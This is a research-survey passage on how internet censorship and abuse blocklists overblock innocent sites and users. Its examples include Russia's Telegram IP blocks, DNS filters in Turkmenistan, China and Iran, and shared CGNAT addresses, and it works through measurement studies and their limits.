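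A total taken from the listed ranges can also undercount the blocking, because providers blocked some addresses that were not on the official list. Evdokimov found that some providers blocked proxy servers, which relay traffic to Telegram, before those servers' addresses were listed. Many providers also looked up the current addresses of banned domain names and blocked those automatically, so the owner of a banned name could point it at somebody else's address and get that blocked too. The European Information Society Institute's *Third Party Intervention Submission* (2017) notes that Roskomnadzor had known about this weakness since 2012, and that people had used it to block Wikipedia and news sites.

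### The missing map from addresses to sites

No published study seems to have matched the ranges blocked in 2018 to the sites or users behind them. The nearest thing is one line on Evdokimov's slides, which lists about 34,000 affected services under the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su but doesn't explain the method. The figure leaves out .com and all other foreign domains, so it can't be a total for the services Russians use.

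Taken at face value, the count amounts to one affected Russian service for every 560 addresses blocked at the peak, whereas in Spain a handful of addresses served hundreds of thousands of domains. The two counts cover different sets of names, so the ratio between them means little.

A researcher could still attempt the missing study. The leaked copies of the blocklist go back to 2012, and OpenINTEL was already looking up domain names in bulk every day in 2018. Comparing its records for 22 April with that day's blocklist would show how many names depended entirely on addresses on the blocklist. The comparison would still miss most apps and devices, which often connect to host names that aren't on any list of websites.

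### Cinema tickets and dental scanners

Meduza's *The damage done* is a list of disrupted services compiled about two weeks into the campaign. Many of its 24 entries are apps or devices, including online games, smart televisions, blood-pressure monitors and dental scanners that couldn't reach a server to check their licences. Meduza warns that it couldn't verify that Roskomnadzor's blocks caused any of the problems. For many entries, the only evidence is that the trouble started after the blocks did.

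The case is stronger where the part that failed is known to have come from Google or Amazon. Google's reCAPTCHA, which websites use to keep out bots, stopped working for many Russians. The Russian Association of Motor Insurers relied on it for online sales, and said it sold a quarter of its usual number of policies on 23 April. This is one of the few figures for business lost during the campaign. It covers one day, and some drivers probably bought their insurance later or elsewhere, so it can't be turned into an annual loss or applied to other companies.

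The sports site Sports.ru lost a font that it loaded from Google, and the car-sharing company Delimobil lost its maps. A count of "affected services" would give the missing font the same weight as a failed insurance sale.

Some entries may have nothing to do with Telegram. Checkouts at the O'Key supermarket chain failed for about half a day on 17 April. A local news site suggested that the blocks could be the cause, but the company blamed its internet provider, Beeline. By contrast, the radio station Govorit Moskva told Meduza's reporters that its website had become unreachable when providers blocked a range of IP addresses it used.

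Juri, a network operator, wrote on 23 April that Hetzner and OVH couldn't serve some Russian customers, and that about 70 of 600 known addresses for Google's website were on the blocklist. If visitors were spread evenly over the 600, about one connection in nine would have failed. This may be why so many people described intermittent outages.

Google said it was investigating reports that Russians could not reach Gmail and YouTube, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Internet Users Suffer Under Chaotic Telegram Ban* (2018). In Moscow, Lokshina (2018), who ran Human Rights Watch's work on Russia, found Amazon's shop, Google Search and an airline's website unavailable over one weekend.

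Roskomnadzor denied that blocking Google and Amazon addresses had disrupted online services. It also said it hadn't blocked the addresses of google.ru, Google Play or Google Drive. Evdokimov tested the second claim by sending DNS queries to Google. Each query included a user's network, so that Google would return the addresses it gives to users there. Dozens of those addresses were on the blocklist.

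Roskomnadzor's general denial is also hard to believe, though it may well be right about particular outages on Meduza's list. The agency's head, Alexander Zharov, acknowledged in an interview that it had shut down whole networks, some with more than half a million addresses used by unrelated "law-abiding companies". In late April the agency briefly listed addresses belonging to Twitter, Facebook and two of Russia's biggest internet companies, Yandex and VKontakte, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Firms Rebuke Regulator Over Telegram Ban* (2018).

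### Testing the blocklist from 1,095 places

The most thorough study of how Russian providers apply the blocklist came a year after the campaign. For *Decentralized Control*, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2020) worked with Russian activists, who gave them five copies of the list digitally signed by Roskomnadzor. Evdokimov co-wrote the paper, so his talk and this study aren't fully independent.

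The researchers used the signed copies to check a public archive of leaked lists. For each date, they divided the number of entries that appeared in both the signed copy and the archived list by the number that appeared in either. This ratio was above 0.99 every time, including for 27 April 2018, in the middle of the campaign. But they compared single addresses and domain names, apparently not ranges, so the check only indirectly supports the totals in the millions.

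For their tests they used the list of 24 April 2019, which contained 132,798 domain names, 324,695 single addresses and 39 ranges. They first tried to reach everything from 13 places outside Russia and dropped whatever didn't respond. This left 98,098 names, 121,025 addresses and 31 ranges. They then tested from three kinds of vantage point inside Russia:

- six rented servers in data centres;
- 14 home connections belonging to volunteers, at 13 providers;
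- 1,075 remote machines, which they tested with Censored Planet's Satellite and Quack techniques.

Together these covered networks that hold about 65% of Russia's address space. The servers and home connections gave these results:

| | Data centres | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage points | 6 | 14 |
| Over 90% of names blocked | 4 | 9 |
| Over 50% of single addresses blocked | 4 | 1 |
| At least 27 of the 31 ranges completely blocked | 1 | 1 |

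Home providers blocked domain names far more consistently than IP addresses. Nearly all the address ranges were completely blocked at only two of the 20 vantage points. Between one and six were completely blocked at eleven, and none were at seven. A range with even one reachable address doesn't count as completely blocked, so there was probably more filtering than these counts show. Even so, customers of one provider could often reach addresses that customers of another couldn't.

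The data-centre results may overstate how common blocking is on rented servers. Ramesh and colleagues looked into more than 35 hosting providers, and many had no censorship, so the six they used are unlikely to be typical. The remote tests found much less blocking than the tests from home connections, and more than 70% of the DNS resolvers showed little or none. But the remote tests used only domain names, so they couldn't detect blocks on address ranges.

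Very little of the study concerns Telegram. When the researchers plotted the blocklist's growth, they left out the roughly 16 million addresses added in April 2018 because these would have dwarfed the rest of the graph. They also excluded seven address ranges belonging to Telegram from the tests because nothing in them answered from abroad. The paper dates the ban to 2017, a year too early. The researchers tested only what was on the blocklist, so they didn't count the innocent sites that shared the listed addresses.

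The results still cast doubt on whether every Russian lost access to 19 million addresses in 2018. If home providers blocked as inconsistently then as they did a year later, the typical household lost access to far fewer. But providers had a stronger reason than usual to block the address ranges themselves in April 2018, since filtering by domain name doesn't stop an app that connects directly to an address. The comparison between the two years is therefore uncertain.

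### Where the 97% came from

The European Information Society Institute based the 97% estimate in its submission to the European Court of Human Rights on counts of blocked resources from RosKomSvoboda, a Russian group that campaigns against censorship. It took the counts from a web page run by the group, as they stood on 28 June 2017.

They imply 186,779 intended targets and 6.3 million collateral resources, so each target took about 34 others down with it.

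The submission doesn't explain how RosKomSvoboda decided what was collateral, but an earlier count from the group's blocklist site suggests how. The Moscow Times' *State Illegally Blocked 85,000 Websites, Study Says* (2013) reports that the government had blocked 741 addresses hosting 83,000 websites, plus 1,392 sites by name. The group concluded that there was no valid reason to block 98% of the total. It seems to have looked up every site at each blocked address and treated nearly all of them as collateral. The published figures are too rounded to show whether it first subtracted the intended target at each address.

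If RosKomSvoboda used the same method in 2017, its figure assumes that every provider blocked by address. In June of that year, Zharov said that 50–55% of Russian providers had no equipment for analysing traffic and had to rely on address blocks. The rest could in principle block a single name or page without blocking others at the same address, so many of the 6.3 million resources may have worked normally for their customers. Some of those that did not were probably parked or abandoned, as in the Spanish and Italian counts.

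These problems affect the percentage much less than the count. If only half of the resources counted as collateral were real sites that people couldn't reach, collateral damage would be 3.17 million out of 3.35 million, or 94%. Even if only a tenth were, the share would still be 77%. The claim that most of what Russia blocked was collateral is therefore fairly safe, but 6.3 million is a poor estimate of how many working sites Russians had lost access to.

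The share also varies with the type of target. Techdirt's *Russia Piracy Blocking* describes another report by RosKomSvoboda and two partners, which found that blocks aimed at about 4,000 piracy sites also hit 41,000 other sites. Collateral sites were therefore 91% of the total, or ten per target instead of 34. Neither ratio would have predicted the damage from the Telegram campaign, in which the agency blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses rather than the addresses of particular websites.

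### Two years of blocking, and Telegram still worked

Roskomnadzor's press office had said blocking Telegram would take a few hours, but according to Evdokimov, the app mostly worked during the first days and still worked half a year later. On 18 June 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the ban, citing Telegram's willingness to help fight extremism. Baunov's *How a Tech Company Prevailed Against The State In Putin's Russia* (2020) treats the outcome as a victory for the company.

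The campaign achieved almost nothing toward its stated aim, and nobody has calculated the damage it caused. The insurers' lost sales and the 19 million addresses can't be combined into an estimate because there are no figures for how many people the outages affected or for how long.

Roskomnadzor may also have blocked whole cloud networks to pressure their owners into removing Telegram, as Evdokimov suspects. In May 2018 the agency's deputy head said it was talking to 15 foreign hosting companies, which risked being blocked if they kept providing addresses for Telegram, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian State Censor Blocks Tools for Bypassing Telegram Ban* (2018). If Evdokimov is right, the harm to other customers was partly intended, and the agency had less reason to minimise it. But pressure on hosting companies can't have been its only concern, because the same official also announced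 that the agency had unblocked three large networks, and by June it had removed four-fifths of the listed addresses.

The remaining blocks got less attention. In July 2018 an open letter about the collateral damage had no effect, and 3.7 million addresses stayed on the list. By April 2019 the ranges that Ramesh and colleagues tested had shrunk to 735,232 addresses, and none was larger than a /16.

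### The 2026 restrictions

On 10 February 2026, Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was slowing Telegram down across Russia. Users had been complaining for weeks about dropped connections and slow-loading media, according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026). By mid-March, users in several regions were reporting that the app didn't work at all.

Re: Russia, an analysis project, describes the failure of 2018 as the start of seven years of work on isolating the Russian internet. This time the government had equipment in providers' networks that inspects traffic and that Roskomnadzor can control directly. The equipment can slow an app's traffic wherever it is going, without blocking the cloud servers that carry it. In principle this should spare many of the sites that went down in 2018.

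Inspection also causes collateral damage, because the equipment can't identify Telegram's traffic with certainty. Evdokimov observed this in 2018, when he compared the speeds of different kinds of traffic during an early throttling experiment. Traffic in Telegram's format got through at about 22 kilobits per second, while some other kinds reached 7,500. Random data was as slow as Telegram's format. Well-encrypted traffic looks random, so such a filter could slow down any unfamiliar encrypted app, whatever address it uses.

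No measurement of the collateral damage from the 2026 Telegram restrictions appears to have been published. Before those restrictions, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that "collateral blockings" sometimes cut Russians off from key services. The methods used in Spain and Italy would be of little help, because a filter that recognises traffic patterns may not block any addresses, and Roskomnadzor can change its rules without adding anything to the list that providers download.

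Researchers would have to measure speeds instead. They could send the same file over one Russian connection, disguised in turn as an ordinary web page, Telegram traffic and random data, and compare the speeds with those on an unfiltered network. They would also need to repeat the test on many providers and exclude periods when the authorities had shut down mobile internet.

Even then, it would be hard to attribute the damage to the Telegram restrictions, because the government was introducing others at the same time. In the same week of February, the domains of WhatsApp, YouTube, Facebook and several news organisations became inaccessible, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2026). At least 13 sites had disappeared from Russia's national DNS, so users who relied on it would be told that the sites didn't exist (*Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*,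 2026). These sites were targets, so their loss isn't collateral damage.

Many Russians use VPNs to get around such blocks, and this can cut them off from other services. In mid-April, according to OSW, a Polish research centre, more than 20 Russian websites began restricting visitors using VPNs, on the digital ministry's instructions. They included the government services portal and Sberbank, the country's largest bank. OSW also mentions problems with medical services, supermarkets and the railway's website. Someone who leaves a VPN on to read Telegram may therefore be unable to open a bank's website, even though no provider has blocked it.

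## DNS filters that catch the wrong sites

Blocking a site by name is usually far more selective than blocking its IP address, because other sites at that address stay reachable. But it can still overblock in three ways. A rule may match names that merely resemble the target's. A block on a parent name such as example.org also blocks shop.example.org and every other name under it. And false DNS answers can reach users in countries where nobody ordered a block.

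Some false DNS answers come from equipment on the network rather than from a provider's resolver. China, Turkmenistan and Iran use equipment that reads passing DNS queries and forges answers to queries for forbidden domains. It also reacts to queries from abroad, so researchers can study it without entering those countries.

### Turkmenistan's 16,500 rules

Turkmenistan has about six million people, and only 38% of them were online when researchers studied its filter in 2022. Volunteers were scarce, and those working with OONI had tested only about 2,200 domain names there in more than five years. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (Nourin, Tran and colleagues, 2023) describes TMC, a system that needed no volunteers. Like the later ProtoScan study, TMC sent forbidden names to addresses where only a filter could reply.

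A single DNS query was enough to trigger the filter, which returned 127.0.0.1, an address that always refers to the user's own device. Triggering it with a web request was harder, because filters normally require a connection to be opened first. The researchers found that if they sent a request for a forbidden site without opening a connection, then sent it again 5 to 29 seconds later, the filter replied with an order to drop the connection. All the forged packets carried the identification number 30000, which confirmed that they came from the filter.

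Two problems could have made blocked names look unblocked. After a day, the filter stopped responding to the researchers' first machine, so they switched to several rented servers and kept changing their addresses. The filter also covered only about a third of the country's 22,700 addresses, and could react to queries sent to one address but not to the one next to it, so the researchers mapped the filtered addresses first and sent their tests only to those.

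A September 2022 test of 15.5 million domain names found about 122,000 blocked. The filter used a different list for each protocol, blocking 105,660 names in unencrypted web requests (HTTP), 28,640 in encrypted ones (HTTPS) and 17,540 in DNS.

The next task was to work out the rules behind these blocks. The filter uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of texts. TMC inferred each pattern by trial and error:

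1. It took a blocked name, such as account.trendmicro.com.
2. It cut the name into shorter pieces and added random characters before and after each piece.
3. It sent these made-up names to the filter and noted which ones triggered a block.
4. It kept the shortest piece that still did. Here that was ".trendmicro.com", with anything allowed on either side.

This produced about 16,500 rules, of which roughly 6,000 would also block unrelated names. To see how many, the researchers compared the rules with 718 million names from zone files and Common Crawl. They did this on their own computers, without sending anything to Turkmenistan. The overblocking rules matched more than 5.4 million names. These are some of the worst:

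| Text that triggers the rule | Names matched | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| .cyou | 887,000 | DNS, HTTPS | starlink.cyou |
| vpn | 568,000 | HTTP | nordvpn.com |
| porn | 480,000 | DNS | antipornography.org |
| wn.com | 300,000 | HTTP | dawn.com |
| w.org | 217,000 | HTTP | tensorflow.org |
| twitter.com | 175,000 | all three | johnnys-twitter.com |

Some of the 5.4 million matches must be intended targets, although Nourin and colleagues describe them as unrelated to the targets. The "vpn" rule was surely meant for VPN services such as nordvpn.com, and the "porn" rule for sites such as pornhub.com, one of the study's own examples. Those two rules account for just over a million matches, about 19% of the total, and many of these are probably targets.

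The total may also overstate how many sites stopped working. Six of the ten rules with the most matches apply only to unencrypted web requests, and those six account for half of the ten rules' 3.5 million matches. A browser that goes straight to the encrypted version of tensorflow.org wouldn't trigger the "w.org" rule. Other sites may have been unreachable anyway because Turkmenistan was also blocking large numbers of IP addresses.

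### The rule against "doh."

One of Turkmenistan's DNS rules was probably aimed at DNS over HTTPS (DoH), a technology that encrypts DNS lookups so that a filter can't read them. Many services that offer it have names beginning with "doh.", and the rule blocks every such name. As a regular expression, it is:

^doh\\..\*

The ^ marks the start of the name, and "doh" stands for itself. The backslash makes the following dot an ordinary dot, since a dot in a regular expression otherwise means "any character". The final .\* allows anything, or nothing, to follow. Applying the rule by hand to five names gives these results:

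| Name | Match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| doh.resolver.example | yes | target blocked |
| doh.wa.gov | yes | Washington State's health department blocked |
| www.doh.wa.gov | no, it begins with "www" | unaffected |
| doha.example | no, "a" follows "doh" | unaffected |
| dns.resolver.example | no | target missed, if it offers encrypted DNS |

The rule also matches the websites of the health departments of Pennsylvania (doh.pa.gov) and the Philippines (doh.gov.ph). A list of the exact names of known DoH services would have avoided all of these false matches, and could have included services whose names don't begin with "doh". But someone would have to keep that list up to date, whereas the pattern catches new services automatically.

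### Lookalike names in China

China's national filter, the Great Firewall, has much tighter rules. In *How Great is the Great Firewall?*, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021) built GFWatch to test the firewall's DNS filter continuously. They sent DNS queries from the United States to two machines they controlled in China. Neither machine could answer DNS queries, so any answer was forged. They then repeated the test from China for each name that had triggered a forged answer.

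Between April and December 2020, GFWatch tested an average of 411 million domain names a day, each at least three times. It covered 534 million names in all and found 311,000 censored. By September 2021 it was testing more than 600 million a day, according to Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021).

To separate innocent names from targets, the researchers looked for the shortest name behind each block, which they called the base domain. They added random text before and after each censored name, sometimes with a dot in between and sometimes without. The dot matters because it separates a subdomain from an unrelated name. Suppose the base domain is torproject.org, which belongs to the Tor anonymity network:

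- abc.torproject.org is a subdomain, so it belongs to the target.
- mentorproject.org only happens to end in the same letters, so it is overblocked.

The 311,000 censored names reduced to 138,700 base domains. For about 114,000 of these, the filter blocked the domain and its subdomains but not lookalikes. For another 11,800, it blocked only the exact name. It applied looser rules to the remaining 13,000 or so, which also blocked 41,000 unrelated names, or 13% of all censored names.

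A few rules did most of this damage. The rule for 919.com alone caught 11,227 other names. Another, for jetos.com, caught 2,346, including several that end in "projetos", the Portuguese word for projects. A rule for sscenter.net blocked both chesscenter.net and dentalwellnesscenter.net. Most of the base domains behind the worst rules no longer host anything, so the censors would lose little by removing those rules.

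Hoang and colleagues also considered whether the filter uses a fast but imprecise lookup method that sometimes blocks names at random. None of the 200 million made-up names they tested was blocked, so the 41,000 are very unlikely to be random errors.

Only 25,600 of the overblocked names, or 62.5%, had any DNS record pointing to an address or another name, and some of those probably led to parked pages. The overblocking therefore affected at most about 25,600 working innocent sites, for this list of names and this definition of innocent.

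That definition depends only on spelling, so it can be wrong in both directions. It treats cachedreddit.com as innocent, but the name suggests the site could be a copy of Reddit, which censors might well want to block too. It also treats every subdomain of a blocked name as a target, even one that somebody else runs.

Turkmenistan's rules matched about 130 times as many unrelated names as China's. Much of the gap probably comes from the rules, because both studies used lists of hundreds of millions of names, and a pattern as short as "w.org" matches far more names than "torproject.org" does. But GFWatch measured only DNS filtering and counted only names that were blocked in its tests.

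### Parent names and whole suffixes

GFWatch's figure of 41,000 doesn't include the damage from blocking parent domains. For example, the filter blocked cs.colorado.edu and everything under it. The University of Colorado's computer science department no longer had its home page there, but the block also covered moodle.cs.colorado.edu, where students took courses during the pandemic. In 2021 the filter blocked all the shops on the shopping platform storenvy.com, apparently because one of them sold Uyghur cultural products.

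The damage from such blocks is hard to count because a parent name can have any number of subdomains. On 31 August 2020, the researchers added to their tests more than 30,000 subdomains of names already known to be blocked, such as appspot.com, where Google hosts other people's apps. This sharply increased the number of censored names they counted while barely changing the number of blocking rules.

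An even broader kind of rule blocks every name with a certain ending. Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues (2025), in *IRBlock*, found several such rules in Iran. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they scanned the country's 11 million addresses to find which ones the filter covered. They then tested more than 700 million names against its DNS and HTTP filters, and counted a name as censored only if they saw it blocked on at least three days. They found over 6 million blocked names, belonging to 3.3 million registered domains.

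Tai and colleagues mainly measured how much Iran blocks, rather than overblocking, and didn't sort the 3.3 million blocked domains into targets and innocent sites. They found that 1.7 million, about half, were blocked by rules covering every domain with a particular ending, such as .il (Israel), .com.mx (Mexican businesses) or .my.id (Indonesia).

Whether this is collateral damage, as Tai and colleagues call it, depends on what Iran intended. If the government wanted to block all Israeli sites, the .il rule works as intended, however many harmless businesses it affects. It is much harder to think of a reason to target every business under .com.mx. The 1.7 million figure covers all such rules, so it can't be treated as a count of domains blocked by mistake.

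The three studies may share blind spots because they use similar methods and Nguyen Phong Hoang worked on all of them. All three rely heavily on filters that react to traffic from outside the country. A USENIX article by the team behind GFWeb, a related system, warns that this approach can miss significant parts of China's filtering. In Iran, the method detected filtering on fewer than 1% of addresses at MCCI and IranCell, two of the largest networks. Those networks may be exempt, or they may filter only traffic that starts inside the country.

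### Forged answers that cross borders

A DNS filter can affect people who have never sent any traffic to the country that runs it. Suppose a user in the United States wants to visit www.epochtimes.de. If the user's resolver has no stored answer, it may send a query containing the full name to one of the servers responsible for .de. If the query passes through China on its way to Germany, the Great Firewall can forge an answer. The resolver stores the forged answer and gives it to other users as well.

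Sparks, Neo and colleagues, writing under pseudonyms, measured this in *The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection* (2012). They asked 43,842 resolvers outside the censored networks to look up made-up names, such as www.facebook.com followed by random letters and ".de". Because these names did not exist, any address returned had to be forged. The test worked only because of another kind of overblocking, in which China's filter reacted to "facebook.com" anywhere in a name.

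Researchers found forged answers at 11,579 resolvers, or 26%, in 109 countries and territories. Nearly all the forgeries affected queries on their way to the servers for endings such as .de and .kr (South Korea). Network operators had worried mainly about the root servers, which sit at the top of the DNS, because some had copies in China. The 26% is the share of resolvers that could receive a forged answer, not the share of the world's lookups that failed. Most users of those resolvers were probably not looking up censored names under the affected endings.

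Routes change, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest. In *Few Throats to Choke*, Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain (2018) later used routing data to model the paths from every network to the 100 most popular websites. About 7.4% of the paths crossed Chinese networks, and more than 92% of those started outside China, so nearly 7% of all the modelled paths carried foreign traffic through China. This suggests the exposure was still large, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone received a forged answer, and they gave a tiny network the same weight as one with millions of users.

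In 2020, GFWatch provided direct evidence that public resolvers were returning the firewall's forged answers. Hoang and colleagues looked up censored names at these resolvers and compared the answers with the 1,781 IPv4 addresses they had seen the firewall use in forgeries. They found forged answers for 77,000 names, including 74,715 at Google's resolver and 71,560 at Cloudflare's. These counts can't be compared with the 2012 figure to establish a trend, because the 2012 study counted resolvers rather than names.

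An important cause was that many censored names have their own name servers in China, so a lookup from abroad has to cross the firewall. About 5,100 of the 41,000 overblocked names had all their name servers there. But 11% of the firewall's forged answers reached the researchers' American machine after the real one, so a site might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

The firewall blocked www.beian.gov.cn, a Chinese government site for website licences, and visitors from abroad sometimes ended up on a Facebook error page because the forged address belonged to Facebook. The Internet Archive saved copies of that error page as the government site. The Daily Swig's *Censorship platform is distorting some internet lookups, researchers warn* describes another case, in which a user in South Korea couldn't reach geti2p.net, a site for the anonymity software I2P.

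### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Anyone planning a name rule can find out which known names it will match before turning it on. If r is the rule, and N and T are again the list of names and the targets, the names it would overblock are:

{n ∈ N \ T : n matches r}

Whether a name matches a DNS filter's rule depends only on its spelling, so researchers can check a list of names without looking up their addresses. Nourin and colleagues' 718 million names would take up about 18 gigabytes at 25 characters each, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. The corresponding formula for an address block requires every name's current addresses, which researchers have to keep looking up.

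Counting the names a rule matches makes it easy to compare drafts of the rule. Turkmenistan's "twitter.com" rule matches 175,000 names. A narrower version could match only twitter.com and names ending in ".twitter.com". It would still block m.twitter.com but not johnnys-twitter.com. The difference between the two counts is the number of extra names the broader rule would block. Some of those might be copies of Twitter that the censors also want to block.

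A reviewer could estimate how many of the 175,000 matches have nothing to do with Twitter by checking a random sample. If 380 out of 400 were unrelated, the estimate would be 95%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, or roughly 162,000 to 170,000 of all the matches. Even a glance at the first page of results would have shown that "w.org" was a bad rule.

Testing is harder for outside researchers than for the people who write the rules, because outsiders have to guess the rules from the filter's behaviour and can discover a rule only if a name on their list triggers it. A government that keeps its rules secret could still have its own officials run the full test, or let an independent reviewer run it in confidence.

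Unlisted names are a problem for both insiders and outsiders. A test of the "doh." rule that used only zone files would have missed almost all the health departments, because those files leave out host names such as doh.wa.gov. Even the most complete list can't include matching names registered after the test.

A correct list of matches also doesn't show exactly which lookups will fail, because filters can miss queries when overloaded and may treat IPv4 and IPv6 lookups differently. Martiny and colleagues found that Thailand's filters blocked on average 80% fewer IPv6 lookups than IPv4 ones.

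Cached DNS answers can make the damage last longer than the block. If a forged answer has a 24-hour lifetime, a 20-minute block can affect some users for another day, as happened after Italy's Google Drive block. Operators can reduce this by giving forged answers a short lifetime, but they don't control every resolver that caches them.

The greatest uncertainty is how many people use each domain name. The 11,227 names caught by the 919.com rule may have had hardly any Chinese visitors between them. When China blocked the single name scratch.mit.edu in August 2020, it cut off a children's programming site with about three million users in the country.

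## Abuse blocklists and the people who share an address

Networks also block incoming traffic from certain addresses. A website or mail server may refuse connections from an address because somebody has used it to send spam or attack other machines. If a provider uses CGNAT to share that address among its subscribers, one infected device can get hundreds of other subscribers blocked.

### How an address gets on a list

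Abuse blocklists contain addresses that somebody has linked to spam, password guessing, malware or other attacks. Maintainers gather these addresses from operators' reports and each other's lists, and have to keep removing those that no longer cause trouble. Some lists select addresses by type instead. The Policy Block List of Spamhaus, a well-known maintainer, covers ranges such as the old dial-up pools, where a spammer could get a new address by reconnecting.

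The operator of a website or network then decides what to do with a listed address. It can drop all traffic from it, cap the number of requests, or make visitors prove they are human. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who faced such a test at every site behind Cloudflare. Someone else who shared the user's address had been sending spam, which had put the address on many lists. Cloudflare's general advice was to get a new address, which many subscribers can't easily do.

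According to Spamhaus' *The conundrum that is the modern use of NAT* (2024), one spammer behind CGNAT can get a provider's whole pool of addresses listed, because each connection the spammer makes may leave from a different address. Spamhaus calls the other subscribers "innocent victims of their ISP's policy". It wants providers to block outgoing traffic to port 25, which mail servers use to pass messages to each other and home users no longer need. That would keep most spam from leaving the pool without cutting anyone off from a website, but it wouldn't stop other abuse, such as password guessing.

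### Who applies the lists

A blocklist entry causes damage only when somebody acts on it. In 2019 Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used outside blocklists and 59% blocked listed addresses directly. Of the 34 who answered the questions about reused addresses, 19 thought CGNAT made the lists less accurate, and 26 thought reassigning addresses from one customer to another did. The respondents were volunteers from operators' mailing lists, so they may not be typical.

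*Clairvoyance*, by Li, Akiwate and colleagues, tested from outside whether networks used blocklists, using the same kind of packet counter as Augur. Their computer sent packets to a machine in the United States, forging a listed address as the sender. Before and after, it sent packets under its own address to read the machine's counter. If the counter jumped, the machine had answered the forged packets, so nothing had blocked them. Augur's procedure requires the machine at the listed address to respond, and only about 24% of listed addresses did.

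The researchers tested nine popular free lists. In each of three rounds, they tried 25 addresses from each list that were on none of the other eight, and they inferred that a machine used a list only if it blocked all 25 in every round. Of 222,782 machines, 1.9% used at least one of the nine lists, nearly always Spamhaus's DROP list. Another 21% blocked some of the listed addresses. Two universities confirmed the test's findings about them.

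The 1.9% is a lower bound. The method works only on machines that send little traffic and use an old-fashioned packet counter, and their owners probably take less care over security than most. It also can't detect blocking by a mail server that accepts a connection before checking the sender against a list. The 1.9% doesn't conflict with the 85%, which is a share of operators rather than machines.

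### BitTorrent users and home probes

Ramanathan and colleagues were the first to use a repeatable method to measure how many reused addresses abuse blocklists contain. They followed 151 free lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and found 2.2 million addresses on them.

To find addresses that several people were using at once, they turned to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Its users tell each other the address and port number at which they can reach other users. The researchers' crawler worked like this:

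1. It asked each BitTorrent user it found for the addresses and ports of others.
2. It looked for addresses that turned up with more than one port. Several users could be sharing such an address, or one user could have changed ports.
3. It sent a message to every known port at the address.
4. If at least two ports replied, with different user identifiers, it counted the address as shared.

The researchers found reassigned addresses with RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers connect at home. Logs record each device's address over time. Of 15,703 devices, they kept the 629 that had used at least eight addresses in the same AS and changed address daily on average. They treated the surrounding range of 256 addresses as one that the provider regularly reassigns.

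| | Shared | Reassigned | All listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses found on the lists | 29,700 | 22,700 | 2.2 million |
| Lists with at least one | 60% | 53% | – |
| Average time on a list | 10 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| Gone within two days | 60% | 77.5% | 42% |

The shared addresses make up only 1.4% of the total, but this counts only those the crawler could confirm. In the ten networks with the most listed addresses, about 6% of those addresses used BitTorrent, and the crawler could not check whether the rest were shared. RIPE Atlas devices are mostly in Europe and North America, so the figure for reassigned addresses leaves out much of the world.

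Reassigned addresses leave the lists much faster than others. Ramanathan and colleagues write that this is true of reused addresses in general, but shared addresses stay slightly longer on average than all listed addresses. Most shared addresses leave quickly, so some must stay for weeks. The longest listings lasted 44 days, the full length of the second observation period, so they may have been longer.

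The crawler found two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and fewer than ten at almost 98%. The maximum was 78. Many of the pairs could be two people sharing an address through one home router, in which case blocking the address would affect a single household. At CGNAT addresses the count is far too low, because it includes only people running BitTorrent at that moment. If one subscriber in 20 was doing so, the address with 78 users had 1,560 subscribers. *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) found some addresses with hundreds of thousands of Facebook users.

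### Three times as likely to hit a limit

Cloudflare has since tried to recognise CGNAT addresses from the traffic they send. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed first collected labelled examples by searching reverse DNS records for names containing terms such as "cgnat" and tracing routes from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices. A route that passes through the address range reserved for carriers' translation equipment is strong evidence of CGNAT.

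This gave them over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, about 180,000 belonging to VPNs and proxies, and almost 900,000 with a single subscriber. They trained a program to tell the three types apart by features such as the variety of browsers and of sites visited. It was right 98% of the time on addresses that weren't in its training data, while labelling every address "single subscriber" would have been right about 69% of the time. But Spamhaus complains that many providers give their CGNAT addresses no reverse DNS names, and the program may do worse on providers that are less open about what they run.

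Cloudflare's customers can limit how many requests they accept from one address, and Giotsas and Fayed found that CGNAT addresses hit these limits three times as often as other addresses. Greater abuse doesn't explain the difference. Cloudflare attributed a median of 4.8% of requests from CGNAT addresses to bots, compared with 4.7% for other addresses, and the mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%.

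The likely reason is that shared addresses send more requests. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of 2025 slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, reports that CGNAT addresses send about 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. If a site allows 1,000 requests an hour from each address, one household will rarely reach the limit, but 200 households sharing an address will reach it with five requests each.

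This is the best evidence so far that websites throttle shared addresses more often, though it comes from one company that sells security tools. It also counts addresses rather than people, and each CGNAT address has many more people behind it, so the difference in how many people run into a limit must be much larger than threefold. Cloudflare hasn't published how many of the refused requests came from innocent users.

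Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, needed only the number of requests an address sends each hour. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers took three weekdays of logs from a large CDN, apparently Akamai, where several of them worked. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of numbers down into regular waves, and called an address "massively shared" if it passed two tests:

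- The strongest wave repeats every 24 hours.
- The three strongest waves together reproduce the traffic closely, with R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)² above 0.7.

Here y is the number of requests in an hour, ŷ is the sum of the three waves for that hour, and ȳ is the average over all hours. R² is 1 if the waves match the traffic perfectly.

To find out how many subscribers an address needs to pass both tests, they combined the traffic of addresses that appeared to have one subscriber each. The combined traffic passed once it included 45 to 160 addresses, depending on the network, so an address that passes usually has at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

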